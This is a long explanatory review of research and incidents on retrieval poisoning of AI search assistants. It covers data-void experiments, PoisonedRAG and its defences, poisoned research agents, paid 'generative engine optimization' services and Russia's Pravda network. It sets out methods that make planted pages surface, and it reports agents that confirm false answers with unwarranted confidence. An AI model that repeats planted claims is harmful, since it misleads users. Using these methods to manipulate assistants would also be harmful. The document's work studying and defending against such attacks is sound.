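The assistants had few other sources to find. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* reports that Google's search data for the topic showed a flat line. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain describes a second page, about traffic police who excel at hula-hooping. The interviewer searched for them during the recording, and Google's AI Overview named two of the invented officers.

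Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published a rival page claiming victory at a later contest, but the assistant kept naming Germain as champion. According to Germain, the BBC article and several blog posts had by then repeated the original claim, which helped it even though the BBC article called it false.

When Gizmodo tried the question, Google's AI Overview answered that no prominent tech journalists were known for competitive hot-dog eating. ChatGPT ranked famous technology reporters as hypothetical champions, and traced the claim to a single misleading or humorous source only after more questions. Either the companies had intervened or coverage of the stunt had filled the data void. Google has since explicitly mentioned attempts to manipulate AI answers in its spam policy, a change it calls a clarification (Ticong, 2026, *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages*).

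Germain's test shows that one page can be enough, but a success rate can't be estimated from it. Germain chose a subject that nobody had written about and asked about it in nearly the same words as the page's title. Liu and colleagues tested a new self-hosted blog, which was still uncited after a week and 40 posts.

### How the experiment worked

Guerra and colleagues, at New York University Abu Dhabi, drafted 90 false claims and kept 56. They rejected claims that could do harm, such as one promoting an invented medical regimen, and claims that ChatGPT could already find plenty of material about. As a last check before publishing, they asked ChatGPT about 23 of the 56. It denied 17 and connected the other six to real concepts.

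The claims cover the five kinds of data void that Golebiewski and boyd described, with ten to twelve claims for each. The breaking-news claims add an invented detail to a real recent event, for example that small planes at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were always red. One of the fragmented concepts is "dual proof login shielding", a new name for two-factor authentication. One of the problematic queries is about why governments are using 5G towers to push people into rural areas.

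For each claim, ChatGPT wrote one page of 700 to 1,000 words in the style of a professional publication, and two researchers checked it. Apart from that check, the pages were much like a content farm's articles. Each contained a few invented names or facts, such as a "Prof. Benji Nato" on the airshow page, so that Guerra and colleagues could recognise its content in an answer.

They put the pages on sites with three levels of visibility:

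- High: 20 pages on a domain more than six years old, which other sites linked to and Google indexed automatically.
- Medium: 21 pages on new sites on GitHub's free hosting service, which the researchers submitted to Google by hand.
- Low: 15 pages on similar new sites, which they left for search engines to discover.

For each claim, the researchers wrote a short question in neutral, excited and sceptical versions, and gave all three to ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. They collected all 504 responses on one day, 25 days after the pages went online. The study cost $1,080. OpenAI and Google have since released newer models.

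### How often the pages surfaced

Guerra and colleagues counted a success whenever the response linked to the planted page or repeated its content. This happened in 156 of the 504 responses, or 31%. The answer cited the page in 144 of them, listed the link without using the content in seven, and used the content without a link in five. Counting only links would have missed those last five.

None of the 15 low-visibility pages surfaced in any of their 135 responses. Leaving them out raises the success rate to 42.3%. The appendix's page-by-page results show that 33 of the other 41 pages surfaced in at least one of their nine responses. Someone who only needs a false claim to reach some users therefore succeeds more often than the 31% suggests.

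The page-by-page results also give the raw rate for each kind of void:

| Kind of void | Pages | Responses in which the page surfaced | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking news | 10 | 44 of 90 | 49% |
| Strategic new terms | 11 | 33 of 99 | 33% |
| Outdated terms | 12 | 31 of 108 | 29% |
| Fragmented concepts | 12 | 29 of 108 | 27% |
| Problematic queries | 11 | 19 of 99 | 19% |

Breaking-news pages scored highest, but the comparison isn't quite fair because a smaller share of them were on low-visibility sites, where every page scored zero. Only two of the ten breaking-news pages scored zero, so at most two were on such sites, compared with at least 13 of the other 46 pages. Among pages on more visible sites, the gap is smaller, with breaking-news pages scoring between 54% and 61% and the others 38% or 39%.

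### The regression in plain terms

Guerra and colleagues used a logistic regression to separate the effect of the void from the effect of the site. The method works with odds, meaning the chance that a page surfaces divided by the chance that it doesn't. Taking the logarithm of the odds lets the effects of different conditions add up:

log-odds = baseline + kind of void + visibility + page features + assistant + tone + subject + page's own effect

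chance = 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds))

The baseline is −2.52, which corresponds to a chance of about 7%. It doesn't describe any actual group of pages. It is an average over all the conditions on the log-odds scale, and each coefficient measures how far one condition departs from that average. The coefficient is +1.27 for breaking news, +2.86 for high visibility, +1.23 for medium and −4.10 for low. With everything else at its average, a breaking-news page has these chances:

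| Site | Log-odds | Predicted chance of surfacing |
|---|---|---|
| Established domain | −2.52 + 1.27 + 2.86 = 1.61 | 83% |
| New site, submitted to Google | −2.52 + 1.27 + 1.23 = −0.02 | 49.5% |
| New site, not submitted | −2.52 + 1.27 − 4.10 = −5.35 | 0.5% |

So the site a page was on mattered more than the kind of void it filled. The paper reports that high visibility multiplies the odds by 17.5, but that figure compares established sites with an average that includes the low-visibility sites, which had no successes. An ordinary logistic regression would push the coefficient for such a group towards minus infinity. The paper's estimate of −4.10 is finite only because its Bayesian method treats extreme values as unlikely from the start. The more useful comparison is between established sites and new sites that Google had indexed, where the odds differ by a factor of about five (e^(2.86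 − 1.23)).

The predictions are also imprecise because they rest on ten breaking-news pages. The 95% confidence interval for the breaking-news coefficient runs from 0.44 to 2.11. Varying that coefficient alone across the interval moves the predicted chance for a new, indexed site from 30% to 69%.

Pages of the same kind also varied a great deal. According to the regression, about 37% of the variation that the other factors left unexplained came from differences between individual claims. A breaking-news page on a new, indexed site would have about a 20% chance of surfacing if its claim were one standard deviation harder than typical, and about an 80% chance if it were one standard deviation easier. The raw results were similarly split, with five of the ten breaking-news pages surfacing in at least six of their nine responses and four surfacing in one or none. The 49% rate is therefore an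 average across pages that mostly surfaced either nearly every time or almost never.

Guerra and colleagues suggest that breaking news did well because search systems favour recent pages and because the page can be tied to a real event. Loaded questions about conspiracies may do badly because they trigger the assistants' safeguards. They present both explanations as hypotheses, which the experiment can't test.

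### Gemini and ChatGPT failed on different sites

The three assistants had almost the same overall rate: 33% for Gemini and 30% each for ChatGPT and Sonar Pro. The regression found no significant difference between them, and Guerra and colleagues conclude that users couldn't reliably protect themselves by choosing another assistant. The overall rates hide a large difference, though, which appears when the results are split by site:

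| Assistant | Established domain | New site, submitted to Google | New site, not submitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78% | 14% | 0% |
| Sonar Pro | 52% | 30% | 0% |
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 38% | 43% | 0% |

Within each column, all three assistants were tested on the same claims. Gemini was twice as likely as ChatGPT to surface the planted page on the 20 established pages, but a third as likely on the 21 pages on new sites. The regression has no term for combinations of assistant and site, so these opposite patterns cancel out. Its 49.5% prediction for a new, indexed site is probably much too high for Gemini and somewhat too low for ChatGPT.

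Gemini searches with Google, which may explain its pattern if Google's ranking strongly favours domains with a history. Its users would then be fairly safe from a site created last week but more exposed to pages on old domains, which many content farm operators buy. ChatGPT treated the two kinds of site about equally. The claims differed between columns, which may explain some of Gemini's fall from 78% to 14%, but probably not all of it.

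### Sceptical questions and warnings

Planted pages surfaced in 28% of responses to sceptical questions, 31% to neutral ones and 34% to excited ones. The order is what one would expect, but the differences weren't statistically significant. A further test by Guerra and colleagues ruled out any tone or assistant doubling or halving the odds of a planted page surfacing relative to the average, but not smaller effects.

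Surfacing is a loose measure of harm, because an answer can link to a page to cast doubt on it. The researchers therefore checked the 149 responses that cited or used a planted page for any sign of doubt, such as "unverified" or a remark that no mainstream outlet had confirmed the claim. Only 40 had one, and the other 109 (73%) carried no warning. Those 109 were about 22% of all 504 responses, which is a better estimate of how often a user would have been misled than the 31% surfacing rate.

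Planted material appeared almost as often after sceptical questions as after neutral ones, but assistants were more likely to flag it. They added a warning to 41% of what appeared after sceptical questions, compared with 16% after neutral ones. As a result, unflagged planted material appeared in 15% of responses to sceptical questions and 25% of responses to neutral ones. Guerra and colleagues didn't test this last difference for significance, but it qualifies their conclusion that user choices had little effect.

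Gemini warned users least often, in 18% of the cases where it cited or used a planted page, compared with 33% for ChatGPT and 31% for Sonar Pro. Pages with breaking-news claims surfaced most often, and their odds of drawing a warning were about twice the average.

When Guerra and colleagues added two characteristic phrases from each planted page to the neutral question, the pages' success rate rose from 31% to 39%. Asking for newer discussions instead raised it to 34%. X users similarly used a page's wording when they asked Grok about Edward Crabtree by name.

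### Which page features went with retrieval and citation

Guerra and colleagues collected 15 page features, good and bad, from earlier research, including work on generative engine optimization, and tested them before building their pages. They could test them only on ChatGPT, because its website kept a log in the user's browser of the searches it ran and the pages it retrieved and cited. When they reported this to OpenAI, the company said some of the internal data in the log was there by mistake, and has since removed part of it.

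They used 282 questions from BrowseComp, a set of hard research questions designed to make a model search the web. Each question comes with a list of pages that people have found useful for answering it. To study retrieval, Guerra and colleagues compared 894 listed pages that ChatGPT had retrieved with 4,153 that it hadn't. To study citation, they compared 229 pages it had cited with 9,358 it had retrieved but not cited. ChatGPT itself marked the features on each page, and a regression estimated how each one went with the outcome. An odds ratio above 1 in this selection means that pages with the feature did better:

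| Page feature | Retrieval | Citation |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate technical terms | 2.26 | 1.71 |
| Statistics | 2.11 | 1.17 |
| Attribution to outside sources | 1.34 | 1.22 |
| Safety guidance | 1.25 | not significant |
| Summary near the top | not significant | 1.32 |
| Authoritative tone | not significant | 0.75 |
| Plain-language explanations | not significant | 0.53 |
| Fluent prose | 0.67 | 0.58 |
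| Keyword stuffing | 0.37 | not significant |

Guerra and colleagues interpret this as a preference for concrete evidence over polish. That may be right, but ChatGPT may simply have been looking for the answer. A typical BrowseComp question asks for a football match with a particular number of yellow cards and substitutions, and the page that answers it will be full of statistics and may contain hardly any prose. The measure of summaries is also shaky, because the human annotators who checked the labels agreed poorly on what counted as a summary.

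Wan and colleagues had found that adding scientific references to a paragraph didn't make a model more likely to accept its answer. The two results are compatible because an assistant can link to a page that didn't affect its answer, and because Guerra and colleagues measured associations, while Wan and colleagues edited the text.

In the main experiment, the features made no detectable difference. Guerra and colleagues gave 46 of the planted pages all five features that had been associated with retrieval or citation, and removed them from the other ten. The odds ratio for pages with the features was 0.91, slightly below 1 and not significant. The experiment ruled out large effects, but with only ten pages in the smaller group it could have missed a modest one. The lack of a detectable difference makes sense in a data void, where a planted page has few competitors.

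### How much of this applies to a live event

Every question in the experiment contained the false claim or the invented term. In one, the asker says they were at the Singapore Airshow and wants to know why so many small aircraft were red. Guerra and colleagues worded the questions this way because they were studying people who had heard a rumour and gone to look it up. In their example of an invented supplement called Ulvexa, they would ask whether Ulvexa is safe, but not which supplements are safe for children.

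The results therefore apply mainly to the question "who is Edward Crabtree?" They are much weaker evidence about "who disarmed the gunman?", and none of the percentages above apply to that question.

The events were also quiet. For ethical reasons, nearly all the breaking-news claims concerned summits, trade fairs like the CES electronics show, and similar occasions like Singapore's budget. Nobody was investigating whether small planes at the airshow were red, so a correction was unlikely and the void could last all 25 days. At Bondi, by contrast, reporters filled the gap around Ahmed al Ahmed's name in about three hours.

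Guerra and colleagues made one exception and attached a claim about acrylic nails to the heavily covered Epstein files. It surfaced in one of nine responses, compared with a predicted 49.5% for a breaking-news page on a new, indexed site. A claim about a fungus-based plastic surfaced just as rarely on the same kind of site, even though it was attached to a little-noticed meeting on renewable energy, so these results don't show that heavy coverage protects people.

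In other ways the experiment probably understates the danger. Each claim appeared on only one page, so Guerra and colleagues regard their success rate as a lower bound. A real campaign would have more pages, and Schuster and colleagues found that models give extra weight to a claim they read twice. But the assistants might also be less likely to repeat a planted claim about a killing than one about red aeroplanes, which would lower the rate.

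Timing is the biggest obstacle to applying the results to breaking news. Google took up to two days to index the pages, and AI companies' crawlers didn't reach the established site until ten days after launch. Guerra and colleagues then started asking the assistants questions, repeating them daily until the answers settled. They judged the answers settled on day 25, when more than 80% of each assistant's outcomes matched the day before. Even over the last five days, between 23% and 34% of the claims changed outcome at least once, depending on the assistant. The paper gives no success rates for earlier days, so it can't show what an assistant would have answered in the first hours.

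Germain's page, on an existing personal site, surfaced in less than a day. The low-visibility pages, on new sites that nobody had submitted to Google, hadn't surfaced after 25 days. Guerra and colleagues didn't test Grok, but this delay is further evidence that Grok got the Crabtree story from posts on X and not from the hours-old fake site.

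## Poisoning what an assistant reads: laboratory attacks and a live publishing test

Guerra and colleagues had to wait for search engines to find their pages. Laboratory researchers can skip that step by putting false documents straight into the collection that a system searches. Both methods are retrieval poisoning, which means placing documents where a system will fetch them in order to change its answer. Laboratory tests show how a model responds once it has been given a false page. They also let researchers compare defences, which outsiders can't install in ChatGPT or Gemini.

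### Two conditions for a planted text

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) ran the attack that many later studies use as their test case. They took a question, such as who runs OpenAI, chose a wrong answer, such as Tim Cook, and had GPT-4 write short texts that supported it. For the attack to work, the system must retrieve these texts, which in their set-up means the texts must resemble the question more closely than almost everything else in the collection. The texts must then lead the model to the chosen answer.

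Planted texts rarely work if they meet only one of the two conditions. In one of the collections tested, texts that the system always retrieved but that contained no false answer succeeded for 3% of questions, and texts that could force the false answer but that the system never retrieved succeeded for 2%.

The three collections each held between 2.7 and 8.8 million texts from Wikipedia and the wider web. Zou and colleagues planted five texts for each of 100 questions per collection, and the system gave the model the five texts most similar to the question. Google's PaLM 2 gave the wrong answer the researchers had chosen to 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions in the three collections. Across eight models, the rate ranged from 88% to 99%. Without planted texts, the system answered 70% to 83% of the questions correctly.

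Five planted texts among millions could mislead the model because it read only five texts per question, and nearly all of those were planted. When the system retrieved more than five, it also picked up genuine texts, and the attack succeeded less often. An agent that could search several times before answering gave the wrong answer less often, on 52% to 72% of questions.

These were models from 2023, and later ones have done better when fewer of the texts were planted. In *TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o still repeated the false answer for 24% to 48% of questions, depending on the collection, when one of the five texts was planted. Attacks have improved too, and *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes an attack that uses a single text per question and outperforms earlier attacks.

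### What the laboratory leaves out

Zou and colleagues assume that the attacker can write to the collection, pointing out that anyone can edit Wikipedia or put up a website. But before a new web page can be used in an answer, a search engine has to find it, index it and rank it above competing pages. None of the 15 planted pages that Guerra and colleagues left for search engines to discover ever surfaced.

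The laboratory retriever also compared only the wording of texts and questions, ignoring a site's age, its reputation and the links pointing to it. The attackers knew each question in advance, and nobody was adding corrections to the collection. The 97% therefore measures what a model does when nearly all the texts it reads are false, and gives little evidence of how often an attack on a commercial assistant would succeed. A data void comes closest to the laboratory's conditions, because a planted page there has few genuine pages to compete with.

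### Answering from each page separately

Zou and colleagues tried several simple defences, and none worked well. Rewording the question before searching lowered the attack's success rate in one collection from 97% to 87%. Deleting duplicate texts had no effect because the planted texts differed slightly from one another. A check for unnatural wording also flagged many genuine texts.

Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, proposed a more thorough defence called RobustRAG. An ordinary system gives the model all the pages at once, so one false page can sway its reading of the rest. RobustRAG keeps them apart:

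1. The model answers the question from each page separately, and says "I don't know" if the page doesn't help.
2. The system collects the keywords from these answers, counting each keyword at most once per answer.
3. It discards keywords that appear in too few answers.
4. The model answers the question again using only the surviving keywords, without seeing any page.

With the defence, a planted page can add at most one to the count for its false name, however often it repeats the name. In tests on news questions, with ten pages per question, one of them planted, the small model Mistral 7B gave the false answer 80% of the time without the defence and 15% with it. The defence raised its share of right answers from 16% to 72%.

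With this method, Xiang and colleagues could also prove for 38% of the news questions that no single planted page, whatever it contained, could change a right answer to a wrong one. The guarantee weakens as more pages are planted and disappears when five of the ten are planted. They consider a small number of planted pages realistic for web search, because an attacker is unlikely to control all the top results.

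That is reasonable for most searches but not for a data void. Suppose an assistant finds ten pages about the shooting in the invented small town, two of them planted with the same false name, and takes a simple majority vote among the pages that name a gunman:

| When someone asks | Pages with the right name | Pages with the false name | Pages with no name | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A week later, after wide coverage | 7 | 2 | 1 | Right name wins, 7 to 2 |
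| The next morning | 3 | 2 | 5 | Right name wins, 3 to 2 |
| Two hours after the attack | 0 | 2 | 8 | False name wins, 2 to 0 |

Every row has the same number of planted pages. The attack succeeds in the last row because only the planted pages answer the question, even though the other eight of the ten pages are genuine. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge this limit, noting that when planted pages outnumber the useful ones, even a person couldn't work out the right answer from the pages alone.

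RobustRAG's keyword filter has the same weakness. It lowers its threshold when few pages contain an answer, to avoid discarding everything. Under the default settings for short answers, the filter keeps a keyword that appears in at least a fifth of the answers, so when five or fewer pages contain an answer, a keyword from a single page is kept.

The eight honest reports do contain relevant information, because "police have not identified a suspect" addresses the question. RobustRAG would probably record such a page as "I don't know" and ignore it. If it instead counted each one as a vote for "not known yet", the false name would lose 8 to 2. But under the same rule, the system would have refused to answer the next morning, when three pages had the right name and five had none. Zhou and colleagues cite an estimate that about 70% of retrieved documents don't directly contain the answer, so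 a system that counted every such page as a vote would refuse many ordinary questions. It would have to distinguish reports that the name is unknown from pages that merely don't mention it.

### Removing pages that look alike

Zhou and colleagues designed TrustRAG for cases where most pages are planted. Its first stage converts each page into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, sorts the pages into two groups, and removes a group whose pages are suspiciously similar. This works because attackers usually have a model write several versions of the same text. If a group contains only one planted page, its pages share few phrases, so the system keeps them for the next stage.

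In the second stage, the model writes down information about the question from its training. It compares this with the remaining pages, discards whatever conflicts or seems irrelevant, and then chooses whether to answer from its training or from the pages.

The table shows the percentage of questions for which a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, gave the attacker's answer. The questions come from Natural Questions, a standard test set.

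| Share of retrieved pages planted | No defence | RobustRAG | TrustRAG, first stage only | TrustRAG, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 73 | 27 | 50 | 9 |
| 40% | 93 | 46 | 2 | 1 |
| 60% | 97 | 63 | 3 | 1 |
| 80% | 98 | 75 | 19 | 1 |
| 100% | 98 | 83 | 6 | 2 |

RobustRAG got steadily worse as the share of planted pages grew, as expected from the small count. TrustRAG barely changed, and it got 83% of the questions right even when every page was planted. With no true page to read, the model must have relied mainly on what it had learned in training. It got 70% of these questions right without any search.

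TrustRAG therefore did well on questions that the model could mostly answer by itself. Models rely more on search for news. In tests by Xiang and colleagues, an older model, Llama 2, answered 2% of the short-answer news questions correctly without search and 61% with it. A model asked about a gunman two hours after an attack has no knowledge of its own to check the pages against, so the second stage is of little use.

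The first stage needs no prior knowledge and could help against a group of sites that publish versions of one invented story. It does little against a single planted page, as the 50% in the first row shows. It could also remove honest reporting, because early stories about an event are often very similar, repeating the same police statement or news agency report, but Zhou and colleagues didn't test that case.

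Newer defences make similar assumptions. *SeCon-RAG* (2025) also removes tight clusters of pages, on the grounds that planted pages tend to share phrasing. *PRA-RAG* (2026) combines the evidence from several small samples of the retrieved texts, but its default test has one planted text out of eight (20%, rounded down).

These defences also slow down answers, which matters to a company that answers millions of questions a day. Zhou and colleagues found that TrustRAG took about twice as long as an undefended system and RobustRAG 11 to 12 times as long, although Xiang and colleagues, who developed RobustRAG, had measured a slowdown of at most 3.7 times. Unlike reliability scores, neither defence takes into account which site a page came from. Xiang and colleagues also chose to ignore rankings and publication times because attackers can manipulate them.

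### Agents that search more than once

Commercial search assistants now work as agents that read some results, decide what is missing and search again. This gives them a chance to notice that nothing else supports a false page. Salesforce's *Poisoning the Well* tested whether agents do notice. It used two open-weight models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, and 641 questions from BrowseComp, the set of hard research questions that Guerra and colleagues also used.

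When the researchers inserted a false page directly into the search results, the agents gave the page's answer to about 80% of the questions. Whether the page appeared in the first search or the fifth made little difference. The agents then searched less and reported more confidence in their answers. They tried to confirm the answer they had instead of looking for another, and often reported it even when they found no support for it.

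In a more realistic test, the researchers put one false page per question into a collection of more than 100,000 genuine documents and left the agents to find it. The larger model gave the false answer to 22.9% of the questions, and its accuracy fell from 21.9% to 9.0%. The questions were hard, and the agent got nearly four in five wrong even with clean sources. Accuracy fell by about 13 points, so roughly 10 of the 23 points must be questions the agent would have got wrong anyway, where the attack only replaced one wrong answer with another.

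Salesforce discloses in the post that it sells software meant to protect agents, but other tests had similar results. *SafeSearch* (2025) exposed agents built on 15 models to unreliable websites in 300 test cases, and the worst combination of model and agent setup failed in 90.5% of them. Models that reason before answering and agents set up for deep research failed less often. Misinformation that is hard to verify did the most damage, and claims about an event a few hours old are among the hardest to verify.

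*Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026), by Tingwei Zhang, Harold Triedman and Vitaly Shmatikov of Cornell Tech, shows that an attacker may need very little text. In one example, the researchers added 13 words about an invented service to the search preview of a Reddit page, and the agent's report recommended that service in its opening sentences. They attacked three open-source systems but, according to Search Engine Land, did not try OpenAI's or Google's deep research products, because that would have meant publishing altered content on the open web.

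### Publishing where assistants already look

Liu and colleagues, at Fudan University in Shanghai, did publish on the open web. Like Guerra and colleagues, they had no special access to the assistants, but they posted on platforms the assistants already cited instead of building websites.

To find out which platforms those were, they collected 17,211 citations from the ten assistants' answers to their 120 questions. The citations led to 6,356 domains, but the top twenty received between 21% (DeepSeek) and 71% (Baidu's Wenxin) of each assistant's citations. Citations for news questions were more spread out than those for other kinds of question. Some assistants favoured their owners' sites. ByteDance's Doubao gave 26% of its citations to ByteDance domains, 13.5 times the share those domains received from the other assistants.

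On average, nearly 13 of an assistant's 20 most-cited domains let ordinary users publish. Liu and colleagues opened new accounts on 22 publishing platforms linked to frequently cited domains and tried to post. On 15 platforms, the barriers to opening an account and posting were low or medium, and 18 of the 22 reviewed posts within minutes or without visible delay. Reddit, which had 572 citations, was one of the harder platforms because it requires new users to build a reputation and its communities delete posts readily.

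The researchers call this a citation–governance gap, in which one company decides what people may publish and another decides what to present as evidence. A platform may reasonably let anyone post a hobby article within minutes, but this becomes a problem when an assistant cites that article the same way it cites a newspaper's.

The main test covered three subjects, with an article on each published on nine platforms. One subject was the "Cactus Gravity Protocol", an invented method for handling spacecraft fuel. Within seven days, eight of the ten assistants had cited an article about it. The table covers each assistant's answers from the day of its first citation onward. A "planted detail" is an invented name or figure that could only have come from the articles.

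| Assistant | Answers | Linked to a planted article (%) | Repeated a planted detail (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuanbao (Tencent) | 5 | 100 | 0 |
| Grok | 32 | 94 | 53 |
| Doubao (ByteDance) | 35 | 86 | 66 |
| Kimi (Moonshot) | 20 | 65 | 50 |
| Wenxin (Baidu) | 25 | 64 | 48 |
| Google AI | 33 | 45 | 6 |
| Perplexity | 35 | 37 | 0 |
| ChatGPT | 20 | 35 | 10 |
| Qwen, DeepSeek | 0 | never | never |

Assistants sometimes cited the articles without repeating their false content. Perplexity linked to the articles in more than a third of these answers but repeated none of their details, while Doubao repeated details from them in two-thirds.

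The table makes the attack look more successful than it was because it leaves out the days before each assistant's first citation. Over the whole week and all three subjects, 17.5% of the 1,004 answers linked to a planted article and 7.5% repeated a planted detail. Results varied widely by subject. One of the other two subjects was an old debate, whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years. Only three assistants cited the articles on it, and only 3 of the 85 answers from then on repeated a planted detail. Liu and colleagues caution that the subjects differed in several ways, but the result is consistent with planted articles having more influence on subjects with little other coverage.

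They repeated the test with ten more invented subjects, including a television show, a bookshop and a soy milk stall, publishing three posts on each. Nine of the ten appeared in at least one assistant's answers within a week. Of all 2,100 answers, 32% linked to a planted post and 29% repeated a planted detail. The tenth subject, a scented storage box, apparently failed because the assistants misread its name.

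### Forty posts that nobody cited

In another experiment, the researchers wrote pairs of matching articles about five little-known travel destinations. They put one article of each pair on a platform that assistants often cited and the other on a site that assistants rarely or never cited. The article on the often-cited platform surfaced first in all five pairs.

Liu and colleagues then added more posts on the rarely cited sites to see how many it would take to catch up. In the best case, a post surfaced after 20 articles; in the worst, 40 articles on a self-hosted blog went uncited for a week. Publishing many pages, which AI makes easier, achieved less than putting one page on a site that was cited more often.

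This is somewhat reassuring about newly created content farms, at least in their first days, but not about farms on old domains or anyone who posts on someone else's platform. A week may also be too short a test, because some of the pages that Guerra and colleagues planted on new sites had surfaced after 25 days.

The advantage of posting on a well-known platform fits the Bondi Beach case, where Grok probably got the false name from X posts. A filter for suspicious new domains does little against such posts because they appear on an established domain.

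### How long a planted page takes to appear, and to disappear

Doubao cited the invented fuel protocol on the first day after publication, while citations in ChatGPT and Wenxin took three to five days to build up. If searches about an event peaked on the first afternoon, most readers would have moved on before the slower assistants caught up. But these delays are not reliable, because the assistants may fetch pages about a major news story faster than pages about an obscure one. Liu and colleagues avoided politics, health and public safety for ethical reasons, so they have no measurements from a live emergency.

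Assistants can keep citing a page after it has been deleted. The researchers deleted all their articles on the eleventh day, but Doubao still cited the deleted pages about the fuel protocol on each of the next four days. Several other assistants did the same, though less often. The researchers suspect the cause was cached copies or slow updates to the search index. Assistants may therefore repeat a mistaken story for days after an outlet withdraws it.

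The researchers suggest that assistants limit how much any one domain can contribute, give less weight to recent posts by ordinary users, and look for bursts of similar posts. They haven't tested these measures. Giving less weight to recent posts would be a drawback in breaking news, where an eyewitness's post may be the first accurate report. All ten companies received the findings, and six acknowledged them, including OpenAI, Google and Perplexity.

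### Paying someone else to do it

Companies already sell this as a service, usually called generative engine optimization. Much of it is ordinary marketing, such as helping a firm describe its real products clearly. Liu and colleagues found 13 providers, with advertised prices from $280 a year to $2,500 a month. Most offered to monitor what assistants say about a client and to write content for the client. Between three and six also offered to spread that content across several publishing platforms; the paper gives two different counts.

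The researchers paid one provider $14 for its cheapest option to promote an invented medical imaging technique. Within 28 minutes of payment, the vendor had published 13 posts on five platforms, using accounts that had previously posted on unrelated subjects. An hour later, Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated its invented details. The test shows that a buyer needs no technical skill and that the delay can be short enough to matter on the day of an event. Because it was a single purchase aimed at one country's platforms, it can't show how often such services work.

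China's state broadcaster, CCTV, had staged a similar demonstration for its annual consumer rights broadcast on 15 March 2026. It had an industry insider invent a fitness wristband, the Apollo-9, with impossible features. The insider used optimization software bought on an ordinary shopping site, according to China Media Project's *AI Poisoning* (2026). The software produced just over ten fake articles, and within days two AI models were ranking the wristband highly, according to Caixin Global's *How Gamed AI Answers Can Lead Investors Astray* (2026). City News Service's *Faked Data Fools AI* (2026) reports that providers told CCTV's reporters they could, for a fee, turn a client's advertisement into what looks like a "standard answer".

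CCTV's televised demonstration was likely to succeed because the broadcaster could choose a product that nobody had written about, so the aftermath is more informative. The Star's *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* (2026) reports that some users still got recommendations for the wristband a day after millions of people could have learned that it was fake. By the time the article appeared, on 19 March, most chatbots had changed their answers to say that it wasn't a real product.

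## Russia's Pravda network and the dispute over chatbot "grooming"

Russia's Pravda network published about 3.6 million articles in 2024, all recycled from pro-Kremlin sources, whereas CCTV's insider needed just over ten to get an invented wristband into chatbots' recommendations. Researchers agree that chatbots sometimes link to Pravda sites. They disagree about how often this happens, and about whether the volume of articles causes it or chatbots link to them only when there is little else to find.

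### A news network with almost no readers

The Pravda network, also known as Portal Kombat, appeared in April 2022, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It is separate from the older site Pravda.ru. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, traced it to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. By early 2025 it had about 150 sites aimed at 49 countries, according to NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). About 40 were Russian-language sites named after Ukrainian cities and regions, and about 70 were aimed at Europe, in languages that included Irish and Finnish. Others covered a theme, such as NATO or Donald Trump. *Claude’s Foreign-Influence Problem* (Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez, 2026) reports that the network has since grown to nearly 300 active sites, which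 published 6.3 million articles in 2025, or about 17,000 a day.

The sites copy and translate material from Russian state media, government agencies and pro-Kremlin influencers, and do no reporting of their own. DFRLab's *Russia’s so-called “Pravda” network expands worldwide* (2025) describes how they spread this material into more languages across Europe, Africa and Asia during 2024. Much of it is propaganda but not false. NewsGuard identified 207 provably false claims in almost three years of the network's output.

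Few people read the Pravda network's content. The English-language site averaged 955 visitors a month, compared with about 14.4 million for the Russian state broadcaster RT. The network's Telegram channels had 43 followers on average and its X accounts 23. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit that studies disinformation, argued in February 2025 that the intended audience was probably AI models. It called the tactic "LLM grooming", after the large language models inside chatbots.

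The evidence that the Pravda network aims to influence chatbots is indirect. NewsGuard quotes John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, telling a roundtable there that "we can actually change worldwide AI" by pushing Russian narratives. But Dougan is known for fake local news sites, not for running the Pravda network. The network's thousands of daily articles, which few people read, could also come from a contractor filling a quota.

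NewsGuard uses "grooming" both for training a model on text that includes the Pravda network's articles and for a search assistant fetching one of those articles while it answers. Only a fetched article can show up as a link.

### NewsGuard's audit of March 2025

NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread, using three kinds of prompt for each claim. "Innocent" prompts were neutral questions about whether the claim was true, "leading" prompts were worded as if it were true, and "malign" prompts were attempts to get the chatbot to write disinformation, in some cases with instructions for getting around its safeguards. The chatbots repeated the false claim in 33.55% of the 450 answers, debunked it in 48.22% and did neither in 18.22%.

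Eight of the ten chatbots show sources, and seven of those linked to Pravda articles. When asked "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", six of the ten presented the ban as fact. There was no ban, because Trump's social network had never been available in Ukraine. One of the six cited three articles from the Pravda network's Trump-themed site.

Headlines saying that Russia had infected a third of chatbots' answers went beyond the data. NewsGuard counted 56 answers that linked to Pravda articles spreading false claims, and some of those answers debunked the claim. Since 151 answers repeated a falsehood, at least 95 of them did so without linking to the network. Some of these came from the two chatbots that don't show sources. But the network copies its claims from elsewhere, so a chatbot could have picked them up from RT or a social media post without fetching a Pravda page.

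### The reply from Manchester and Bern

In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) tested whether grooming was the right explanation. On 22 April 2025 they asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions through the chatbots' ordinary websites, from both Manchester and Bern. Because chatbots' answers vary, they asked each chatbot every question four times in each city, which gave 416 answers.

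Five questions came from NewsGuard's claims. Three more concerned broad claims that reputable outlets had debunked many times, such as that NATO forces were fighting in Ukraine. The last five were written to match details found only in Pravda stories, such as the claim that the Pentagon supervised 13 laboratories developing biological weapons in Armenia.

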